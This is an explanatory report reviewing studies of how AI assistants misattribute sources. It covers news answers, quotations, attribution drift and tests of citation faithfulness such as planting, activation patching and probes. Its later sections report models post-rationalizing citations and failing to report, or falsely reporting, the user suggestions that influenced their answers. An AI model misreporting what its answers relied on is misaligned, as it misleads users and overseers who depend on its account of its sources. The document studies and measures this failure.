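### Serious sourcing problems in news answers

The study behind the BBC and EBU toolkit looked at ordinary answers to news questions, and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives the full results. In May and June 2025, the 22 broadcasters put 30 common questions to the free versions of the four assistants. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They also rated 353 answers to questions of local interest, but the main percentages don't include these.

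The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and serious accuracy problems, including inaccurate quotations, in 20%. Altogether, 45% had a serious problem of some kind.

The report doesn't give the number of answers with both sourcing and accuracy problems, but its totals give a range for the share with a serious sourcing problem and no serious accuracy problem. That share would be 11% if every answer with a serious accuracy problem also had a serious sourcing problem, and higher otherwise. It can't exceed 25%, because 45% of answers had a serious problem of any kind and 20% had a serious accuracy problem. The same calculation gives an approximate range for each assistant.

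| Assistant | Serious sourcing problem | Any serious problem | Serious sourcing problem without a serious accuracy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% | 50–58% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% | 2–16% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% | 0–15% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% | 0–12% |

Gemini accounts for nearly all of the 11%. For Copilot and Perplexity, every answer with a serious sourcing problem may also have been seriously inaccurate.

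Even Gemini's 50% isn't a misattribution rate, because an answer without a serious accuracy problem may still contain small errors, and "sourcing problem" covers missing sources as well as wrong ones. The journalists found no factual accuracy problem in 322 of Gemini's 675 answers and a serious sourcing problem in 483, so at least 130 answers (19%) were in both groups. But 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, which could account for all 130. The published totals therefore aren't enough to determine how often Gemini gave an accurate answer with a wrong source.

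Every answer without a link counted as a serious sourcing problem, so the remaining 30% of Gemini's answers had links but still failed. Some sources did not contain the claim, and others were unsuitable, such as an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. To measure misattribution, an evaluator would have to separate these cases, because an unsuitable page may still support the claim.

Gemini's most distinctive fault was crediting a broadcaster by name without linking to it. The journalists found wrong or unverifiable claims about sources in 54% of its answers, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. Since 42% of Gemini's answers had no links, at least 12% of its answers made such a claim even though they included links. One Gemini answer named NPR, the US public broadcaster, as a source, but none of its 11 links led there.

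The wording of the questions probably encouraged this. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the publisher without using its content. The 54% may therefore be too high for questions that don't mention a publisher.

Perplexity made a different mistake with a Georgian broadcaster. It found nothing on the broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not. To catch this error, an evaluator has to check whether the broadcaster made the claim, not only whether its site covered the story.

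The journalists were judging how AI companies had treated their own employers' work, so they may have been stricter than outsiders. The share of answers with serious sourcing problems ranged from 14% to 51% across broadcasters. Some of that variation may come from how strictly the journalists applied the scale, and some from language, since answers in English were more likely to include links. Editors then checked the serious problems the journalists had reported, which would remove false alarms more readily than find errors the journalists had missed.

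In the BBC's own results, serious sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% of Copilot's answers between December 2024 and mid-2025 but stayed at about 47% of Gemini's. The two rounds included only 362 and 237 answers across all four assistants, and the BBC used some paid versions in the first round.

The EBU (2025) said in its press release about the study that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, so there had probably been no new edition by then.

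### Newer tests of credit to news outlets

In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (March 2026) measured how often AI models name a news outlet at all. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 recent articles from Canadian outlets, with web search turned on. The answers linked to at least one Canadian news site in 52% of cases, but named a Canadian source in the text in only 28%. The naming rate ranged from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT.

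When the researchers asked directly for sources, the naming rate rose to between 74% (Grok) and 97% (Claude). Gemini's 2% rate without such a request also supports the idea that the instruction in the EBU study prompted it to name broadcasters. The studies differed in their questions and method of access to the models, so the comparison is rough.

The naming rate can be high even when the names are wrong, because the audit would count any answer that named a Canadian source, even if it credited the wrong Canadian newspaper.

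The risk of a wrong name is probably greatest when a model answers from its training. Bridgman and Owen also turned off web search and asked models about 2,267 Canadian news stories. The models showed at least some knowledge of 74% of the stories from before the end of their training data, and 92% of the answers that showed this knowledge named no source. Several outlets and news agencies may have covered the same event, and the researchers can't tell which reports a model learned from. If a user insisted on a name, the model might well give a plausible guess.

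In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day, in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Four of the chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, though accuracy fell when the researchers removed the answer options. The researchers also recorded citations, because a chatbot can give the right answer while citing an irrelevant source.

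The chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, where 79% of answers were correct, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers found that English pages often gave different details from the Hindi reports, so the poor choice of source also led to wrong answers.

One of their measures was whether a chatbot cited the BBC article they had based the question on. This is useful for measuring the credit the BBC receives, but it's too strict as a test of misattribution, because citing a newspaper that independently reported the same fact is also correct.

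### Quotations and opinions

In the EBU study, journalists found serious quotation problems in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini, 11% for both ChatGPT and Perplexity, and 4% for Copilot.

These figures combine invented quotations, quotations with changed wording and quotations credited to the wrong speaker. Speaking about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, a union leader told the BBC that union members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions". Perplexity named the right speaker, so this was an error of content.

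Gemini made the opposite error when it credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the view that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia. That was the opinion of Tom Simonts, a financial economist whom VRT quoted in its report.

The EBU doesn't say how many of the faulty quotations had only the wrong speaker, so the study gives no misattribution rate for speakers.

An assistant can also leave out the speaker and present an opinion as fact. The Czech broadcaster ČRo found an answer in which Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. The cited page was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, who was giving his own view. Across the study, 6% of answers had serious problems separating opinion from fact, a category that includes opinions credited to the wrong person.

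Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found the same problem in a task for reporters. They collected 300 documents about the legal dispute over banning TikTok in the United States, mostly news articles and court papers. They put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's documents and cites them. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to specific points in particular court cases. The tools received 10, 100 or all 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which could take at most 100.

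Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% (2 of 15) for NotebookLM. Answers with unsupported statements usually had several, and Gemini's had four on average.

Hagar and colleagues describe two main forms of error. In the first, a tool added its own description of a document, for example that an article was for a general audience. In the second, which they call "attribution drift", a tool turned someone's opinion into a plain statement. For instance, a tool presented a senator's view of the dangers of TikTok, given at a hearing, as undisputed fact. They did not count the two forms separately, so we don't know how many of the errors were drift.

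The 30% figure is also uncertain. With 40 answers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 18% and 45%, and the difference between NotebookLM and the other tools could be due to chance. One person judged all the answers. The researchers treat their results as a guide to the kinds of errors reporters may meet, not as precise rates.

Attribution drift is hard to classify because the document contains the opinion. For example, a newspaper might quote a senator who calls TikTok dangerous. If the answer is only that TikTok is dangerous, credit to the senator is missing. If the answer attributes the opinion to the newspaper, the credit is wrong. A judge that only looks for the statement in the document might accept both answers. The second would fail the test of Rashkin and colleagues, because a careful reader would say "According to the senator" and not "According to the newspaper".

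### True corrections credited to the wrong body

The user can also supply a false credit, which the model then repeats. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, tested this with FalseCite, a set of 82,000 false claims from existing datasets. They gave models each claim alone and with an invented credit, such as "According to the World Health Organization". They picked the credited organization at random in some prompts and chose one whose field was close to the topic in others.

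One prompt to Falcon-7B, a small open model, stated that according to the World Health Organization, Led Zeppelin was only a baseball team. The model replied that, according to the organization, Led Zeppelin was a rock band. This corrected the false claim but credited the organization with a true statement it had never made. The paper doesn't class this reply as a hallucination.

GPT-4o-mini did something similar with a claim that water falling from the sky is called "erosion". It gave the correct terms, "precipitation" or "rain", but suggested that someone had misunderstood the World Health Organization's data. No such data existed. This is less clearly a misattribution, because the model did not credit the organization with the correct terms.

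Adding an invented credit made the models give more answers that the judge considered false. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 24% without a credit to 64% with a random one and 61% with a related one. All three tested models are small or old, so newer ones may be less affected by such prompts.

The judge, GPT-4.1, had no internet access and could not check whether the named body had said anything like that. Mao and colleagues told it to assess the claim itself in such cases, but it still sometimes marked an answer as false because the credit was implausible. A true statement with a false credit could therefore be marked true or false, so the rates don't measure misattribution. An evaluator could use the same prompts to measure it by keeping only the replies that correct the false claim and counting how many still credit the correction to the named body.

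### Papers and court cases

The Tow Center's method of supplying the content would also work for research findings and statements of law. The evaluator could give the model a true finding and ask which paper first reported it, or a legal rule and ask which case established it. The question about a finding is harder to score than one about a news excerpt, because several papers may report the same finding and scholars may disagree about who deserves the credit.

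DeepFact-Bench and Verma's legal test include claims deliberately credited to the wrong source. They test whether a judge notices the error, but not how often an assistant makes it in ordinary answers.

Scholarly references also have several parts that can be wrong independently. In the vaccine example from *OpenBioRQ*, the agent named the right trial but gave the wrong identifier. Someone who checked only one of these would accept or reject the reference depending on which they checked. Scoring the name and identifier separately shows whether the agent credited the wrong research or gave the wrong identifier for the right research.

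In Stanford's study of legal research tools, an answer is "misgrounded" if the authority it cites doesn't support it. Such an answer may still state the law correctly, but if the misgrounded share also includes answers that get the law wrong, it isn't a misattribution rate.

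## Testing whether the model used the source it names

An answer can name the right paper, link to it and report its finding correctly even if the model never drew on the paper. The model may have learned the finding in training and then picked a retrieved page that agrees with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this *post-rationalization* in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, where RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation. They call a citation *faithful* only if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

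Post-rationalization matters most to people who rely on documents to control what a model says. Suppose a shop's AI assistant answers refund questions from its training but cites the shop's policy. The citations look correct until the shop changes the policy and the answers stay the same. Post-rationalization might also help explain why better-supported health overviews were no more accurate in the audit by Agnoli and colleagues.

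### One question, four cases

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model with two documents in its input is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and answers "Berlin". Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2 only praises Berlin's nightlife.

| | The document influenced the answer | The model answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Cites document 1** | Faithful citation | Correct citation, but post-rationalized |
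| **Cites document 2** | Document used, but it doesn't support the answer | Wrong citation, probably chosen because the document contains the word "Berlin" |

The two cases in each row can produce identical text. A judge who compares the answer with the cited document can tell the rows apart, but not the columns. To tell the columns apart, an evaluator has to change the input and run the model again, or examine what happens inside the model.

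Wallat and colleagues derive two checks from their definition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or get it from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should not change either. Failing either check makes a citation suspect, though it may still be unfaithful if it passes both.

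### Planting words in another passage

The check with irrelevant material led to the planting test. Wallat and colleagues ran it on Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite sources in its answers. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited one document, added it to another document and asked the question again. When the altered document was chosen at random, 12% of the new answers that repeated the phrase cited that document for it. The share was 57% when the model had identified the document as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the document for something else.

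Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, reran the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. Their main version has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. Software copies four consecutive words from a sentence, choosing the four with the most letters, and adds them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence. The passage it did cite stays in the input.
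3. The model answers again. Software finds the matching sentence in the new answer and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode that otherwise mentions neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

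The table shows how often the citation moved. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID use passages from Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

| Dataset | Words added to an uncited passage | 95% interval | Words added to a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% | 7.6% |
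| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% | 2.1% |

RAGTruth also has longer answers, so its lower rate could come from answer length or from the kind of text. Either way, a rate from one dataset is weak evidence of how the same model will behave on another.

### Why the test needs a control

A citation may point to the altered passage for reasons that have nothing to do with the added words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

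effect of planting = citation rate with the added words − citation rate without them

For uncited passages, the second rate is zero by design, because removing the four words restores the original input and the researchers used settings that make the model give the same output for the same input. They had to measure the rate for passages from another question. The model and three others cited such a passage without any added words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

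When the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% of the answers cited that passage somewhere. This high rate is not evidence of post-rationalization, because the researchers had picked passages that the answer already cited, so the rate without planting was 100%. Planting lowered it by 10 to 21 points. When they counted only citations on the sentence that supplied the words, planting moved the citation in 11% to 20% of cases.

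Wallat and colleagues had no such control, but they looked for citations attached to the planted phrase, so the same artefact may not explain their 55%. Command R+ differs from Qwen in size and in how it produces citations, and Wallat and colleagues left out answers that did not repeat the phrase. We therefore can't attribute the gap between 57% and 14% for uncited documents to the control.

### Training for correct answers

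Developers often train search agents by rewarding them when the final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this also makes citations more faithful, using three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model. On Natural Questions, the citation moved in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of cases, respectively, compared with 14.0% for the original model.

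None of the agents did detectably better than the original across the four datasets. R-Search did slightly worse on RAGTruth, by 3 points. This fits how the agents learned, since their rewards depended on the answer and, for R-Search, on steps in the search, but never on the citation.

The test could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. On Natural Questions and HAGRID, a 7-point drop would cut the rate in half, so a smaller improvement could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they normally do. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, perhaps because it would otherwise have searched again.

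### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one in seven citations is unfaithful on questions about Wikipedia. But the altered passage contains words from the answer, so citing it may not be clearly unfaithful. The plot summary mentions the Joker several words before it breaks off with "Heath Ledger plays the". A model told to answer only from the passages could treat this as evidence that Ledger plays the Joker. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but have not checked by hand how often it applies.

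Even on that reading, the new citation is bad. Nobody would affirm "According to this plot summary, Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*", because the summary doesn't mention the film and the added sentence is incomplete. The article about Ledger fully supports the claim, and the model could cite only one passage. The test therefore shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a worse source when a better one is available.

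A changed citation doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times and then cited the wrong passage, or it may have known the name from training both times. An unchanged citation doesn't show that the model used the cited source either. An article that states the whole answer will usually match the answer's wording better than a plot summary with four extra words, so a model that only compared wording would often cite the article too. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than 14%.

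The position of the words may also matter, since they always came at the end of the passage. Testing a version that ends with four unrelated words would show whether any odd ending makes the model more likely to cite the passage.

### Changing the fact in the passages

*Cited but Unused* (2026) avoids the problem of partial support by replacing the answer in the retrieved passages. Suppose a model names *Wonderwall Music* as George Harrison's first solo album. The evaluator changes the title to *Electronic Sound* everywhere in the passages, including their headings, and asks again. The model used the passages if it switches to *Electronic Sound*, and relied on memory if it still answers *Wonderwall Music*. The evaluator discards replies that give both titles or neither, and leaves out questions that already contain the answer.

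This test can wrongly class an answer as coming from memory. A model may take its answer from the passages when they are unaltered, but answer from memory when the altered ones contradict what it learned in training. The test also edits all the passages at once, so it can show that the model used the retrieved text, but not that it used the passage it cited.

### How a model decides to add a citation

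van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the causes inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and gave it one document each time. In one run the document contained the answer, and in the other it gave a similar fact about something else. The instructions were to cite the document only if it was relevant.

After the answer, the model had to either open a square bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a period. The researchers copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique known as *activation patching*, and measured how far the preference for a bracket moved:

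score = (patched run − irrelevant run) / (relevant run − irrelevant run)

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers the bracket to the period. A score of 1 means the copied values fully restored the preference for a citation, and 0 means they had no effect.

An early part of the model responded to "Uganda" in the document and passed information to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the internal values at that second "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. Many other components contributed, and disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but no single one could restore most of it. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those that had the largest effects.

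Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model may cite documents based on matching names rather than on whether it took the answer from them. That would make post-rationalization easy, because the model would cite a document about Uganda whether or not its answer depended on it.

Their experiment can't establish this, because the irrelevant documents were on unrelated topics, and a careful reader would also start by checking whether a document was about Uganda. A better test would include a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't tell how much that process overlaps with the one that produced the citation.

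Name matching doesn't fully explain the results of the planting test either. The Batman plot summary already shared the names "Batman" and "Joker" with the question, but Qwen did not cite it until the researchers added words from the answer. Choosing among five passages may work differently from deciding whether to cite a single passage, and the two models may also differ.

The components that van Dort and Heuss found do affect citing. Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening a more strictly selected set of them by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On harder questions that need several documents, strengthening them raised the number of responses with the right answer and exactly the right citations from 4 to 124 out of 6,808, which is still under 2%.

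### Whether an answer came from memory or the text

A model can hardly cite faithfully if its internal states contain no trace of where an answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, found such a trace. They built a dataset called AttriWiki from Wikipedia passages for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they tested whether it could recall a name without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to complete a sentence from memory. Otherwise, they left the name in, so the model had to read it.

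They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state, to tell the two cases apart. The best probe scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording only partly explains the result. The probes were also 92% to nearly 100% accurate on two other sets of questions.

Brink and colleagues also tried a decoy, a paragraph that contained the right answer in an unrelated context. The probe's score dropped to 0.724, and a more complex probe scored 0.541, little better than guessing. Words from the answer can therefore mislead a probe, and they can also lead a model to cite the passage that contains them.

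They also found that when a model knew an answer and the passage contained it too, the probe classed 87% of the answers as coming from the passage. If the probe is right, models usually read an answer from the text even when they could have recalled it, and post-rationalization may be less common than the other tests suggest. But this result is hard to interpret because nobody knows the true source in these cases, and the passage always contains the words that can mislead the probe.

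Choosing the wrong source also made errors more likely. The model made up to about 70% more errors when it relied on an irrelevant passage but should have used its memory, and about 30% more when it relied on memory but the answer was in the passage.

The probes show that information about the source is present, but not whether a model uses it when it cites. Brink and colleagues did not ask the models for citations, so the probes don't explain post-rationalization. A probe also can't identify which of several documents an answer came from, and each model needs its own probe.

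### Telling its own words from supplied ones

An evaluator might ask the model where something came from. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested a basic form of this ability in six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. The models worked through pairs of words in which either the researchers supplied the second word or the model made it up. The model then had to say who had produced the second word.

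When the question came right after each pair, the models identified their own words every time. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from about 50% to 100%, and many of the mistakes occurred when the model had not copied the word correctly.

In another experiment, the questions came only after a whole list of pairs. The models identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the supplied ones, where guessing would give 50%.

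The models did better on supplied words mostly because they tended to answer "supplied". In the rounds without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own, and most models except Llama 3.3 70B could barely tell the two apart. Telling the models whether each answer was right removed the gap on average, but it made one Gemma model systematically give the wrong answer.

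These models' accounts of their sources are therefore unreliable after a longer conversation. This may matter for research agents, which have to keep track of many notes and pages. But the experiment doesn't show how well models distinguish facts learned in training from facts in retrieved pages, because a word the model made up earlier is still in the text of the conversation, whereas a fact from training is not. If the longest conversations exceeded the software's default limit, some early words would also have dropped out of the input.

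### Labels that change the citation

Citations can also depend on information irrelevant to the answer. In the Leiden University thesis *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) tested the effect of labeling documents as written by a human or a language model. Three models answered 500 questions from Natural Questions, each with ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. In one comparison, humans had written all the documents. Abolghasemi labeled the one with the answer as human-written and the rest as machine-written, then swapped the labels.

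| Model | Cited the right document: labeled human | Labeled machine | Correct answer: labeled human | Labeled machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 71.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 69.6% | 80.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4 | 74.0% | 70.6% | 78.4% | 79.4% |

The models cited the right document 3 to 8 points more often when it was labeled as human-written, but the share of correct answers changed by less than 3 points. The same bias appeared when a model had rewritten all the documents, and when invented personal names replaced the word "human". Across all comparisons, adding or changing labels shifted citation quality by 3 to 18 points.

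Since the documents were otherwise identical, the labels caused the change. They may have influenced which document the model drew on, or only which one it cited. The nearly constant accuracy fits the second possibility, but a model that knew the answer from training could have stayed accurate in either case. The instructions also pointed out that some documents came from humans and others from a model, which may have given the labels more influence than they would have on an ordinary web page. All three models are now old, and the GPT-4 version dates from March 2023.

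### Asking models what they relied on

In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested current models in October 2026. They added a suggested answer to each question, as if the user had written "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to end its reply with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge.

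To test whether the suggestion had influenced the model, the researchers asked the same question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of the repeats. They counted it as having no influence if the model had rejected it, or had adopted it but gave the same answer in at least three of the repeats. They left out cases in between.

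Each of eleven commercial models answered 1,708 questions, once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it had no influence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
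| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

Most of the models failed to mention user suggestions that had influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini mentioned them more often, but it also credited the user's suggestion in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had no influence. Suggestions changed its answer in only 282 of more than 3,400 replies, so by a rough calculation nine out of ten of its credits to the user were false.

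A model that answers correctly but misreports which source it used has misattributed its answer. Suppose a user suggests *Wonderwall Music*, and the model would have named that album anyway. If the model reports that it relied on the user, the user may think it had no evidence of its own. Reporting "none" as the source after adopting the suggestion does more harm, because the user will think the model has independently confirmed a guess.

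### Training models to report real influence

Zhou and colleagues used the same repeated questions to train open models. They kept each model's own reply and changed only the last line, which now named the supplied information if that information had influenced the reply and read "none" otherwise. The training examples covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results from a tool and answers from another AI system. The table shows the effect on the 1,708 questions.

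| Model | Credited influential suggestions: before → after | Credited suggestions without influence: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% → 68% | 1% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56% → 74% | 19% → 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22% → 75% | 15% → 15% |

All three models became much better at reporting real influence. False credits fell only for Qwen3-14B and rose for Qwen3-8B. The researchers combine the two columns into *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of other suggestions that it doesn't credit. A model that always answers "none" scores 0.50. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.53 to 0.79, while the best commercial model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.66 without that training.

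Practice in writing the final line does not fully explain the improvement. On a smaller test, Qwen3-8B scored 0.86 after normal training but only 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the labels among the examples. Training the model to admit an influence in its reasoning, which users don't see, raised the score for the reasoning to 0.74 but left the score for the final line at 0.50. The share of correct answers hardly changed, so the training made influence visible without making the model harder to sway.

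The benefit of training depended on the kinds of information in the examples. When Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions, its score for reporting the influence of search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53. When it trained on all four kinds of information, that score reached 0.84. Its score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on long passages that argued for a wrong answer, but stayed at about 0.63 on answers hidden in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model).

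After training, Qwen3-8B still made mistakes in 339 of 2,121 replies, or about one in six. Nearly all the false credits occurred when the answer agreed with the supplied information, so the model still sometimes credited information that matched its answer but hadn't influenced it. Asking the question again without the information is a safer check, but it requires four extra replies for every answer.

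Repeating the question with a page removed can also miss pages the model used. If two retrieved pages both contain the answer, removing either one may change nothing, so neither counts as influential even if the model used both. Removing a page may also change nothing if the model could have given the same answer without it. An assistant trained on this test could therefore stop citing pages that readers need to check its answers. Developers could avoid this by keeping the supporting links and separately stating what the answer depended on.
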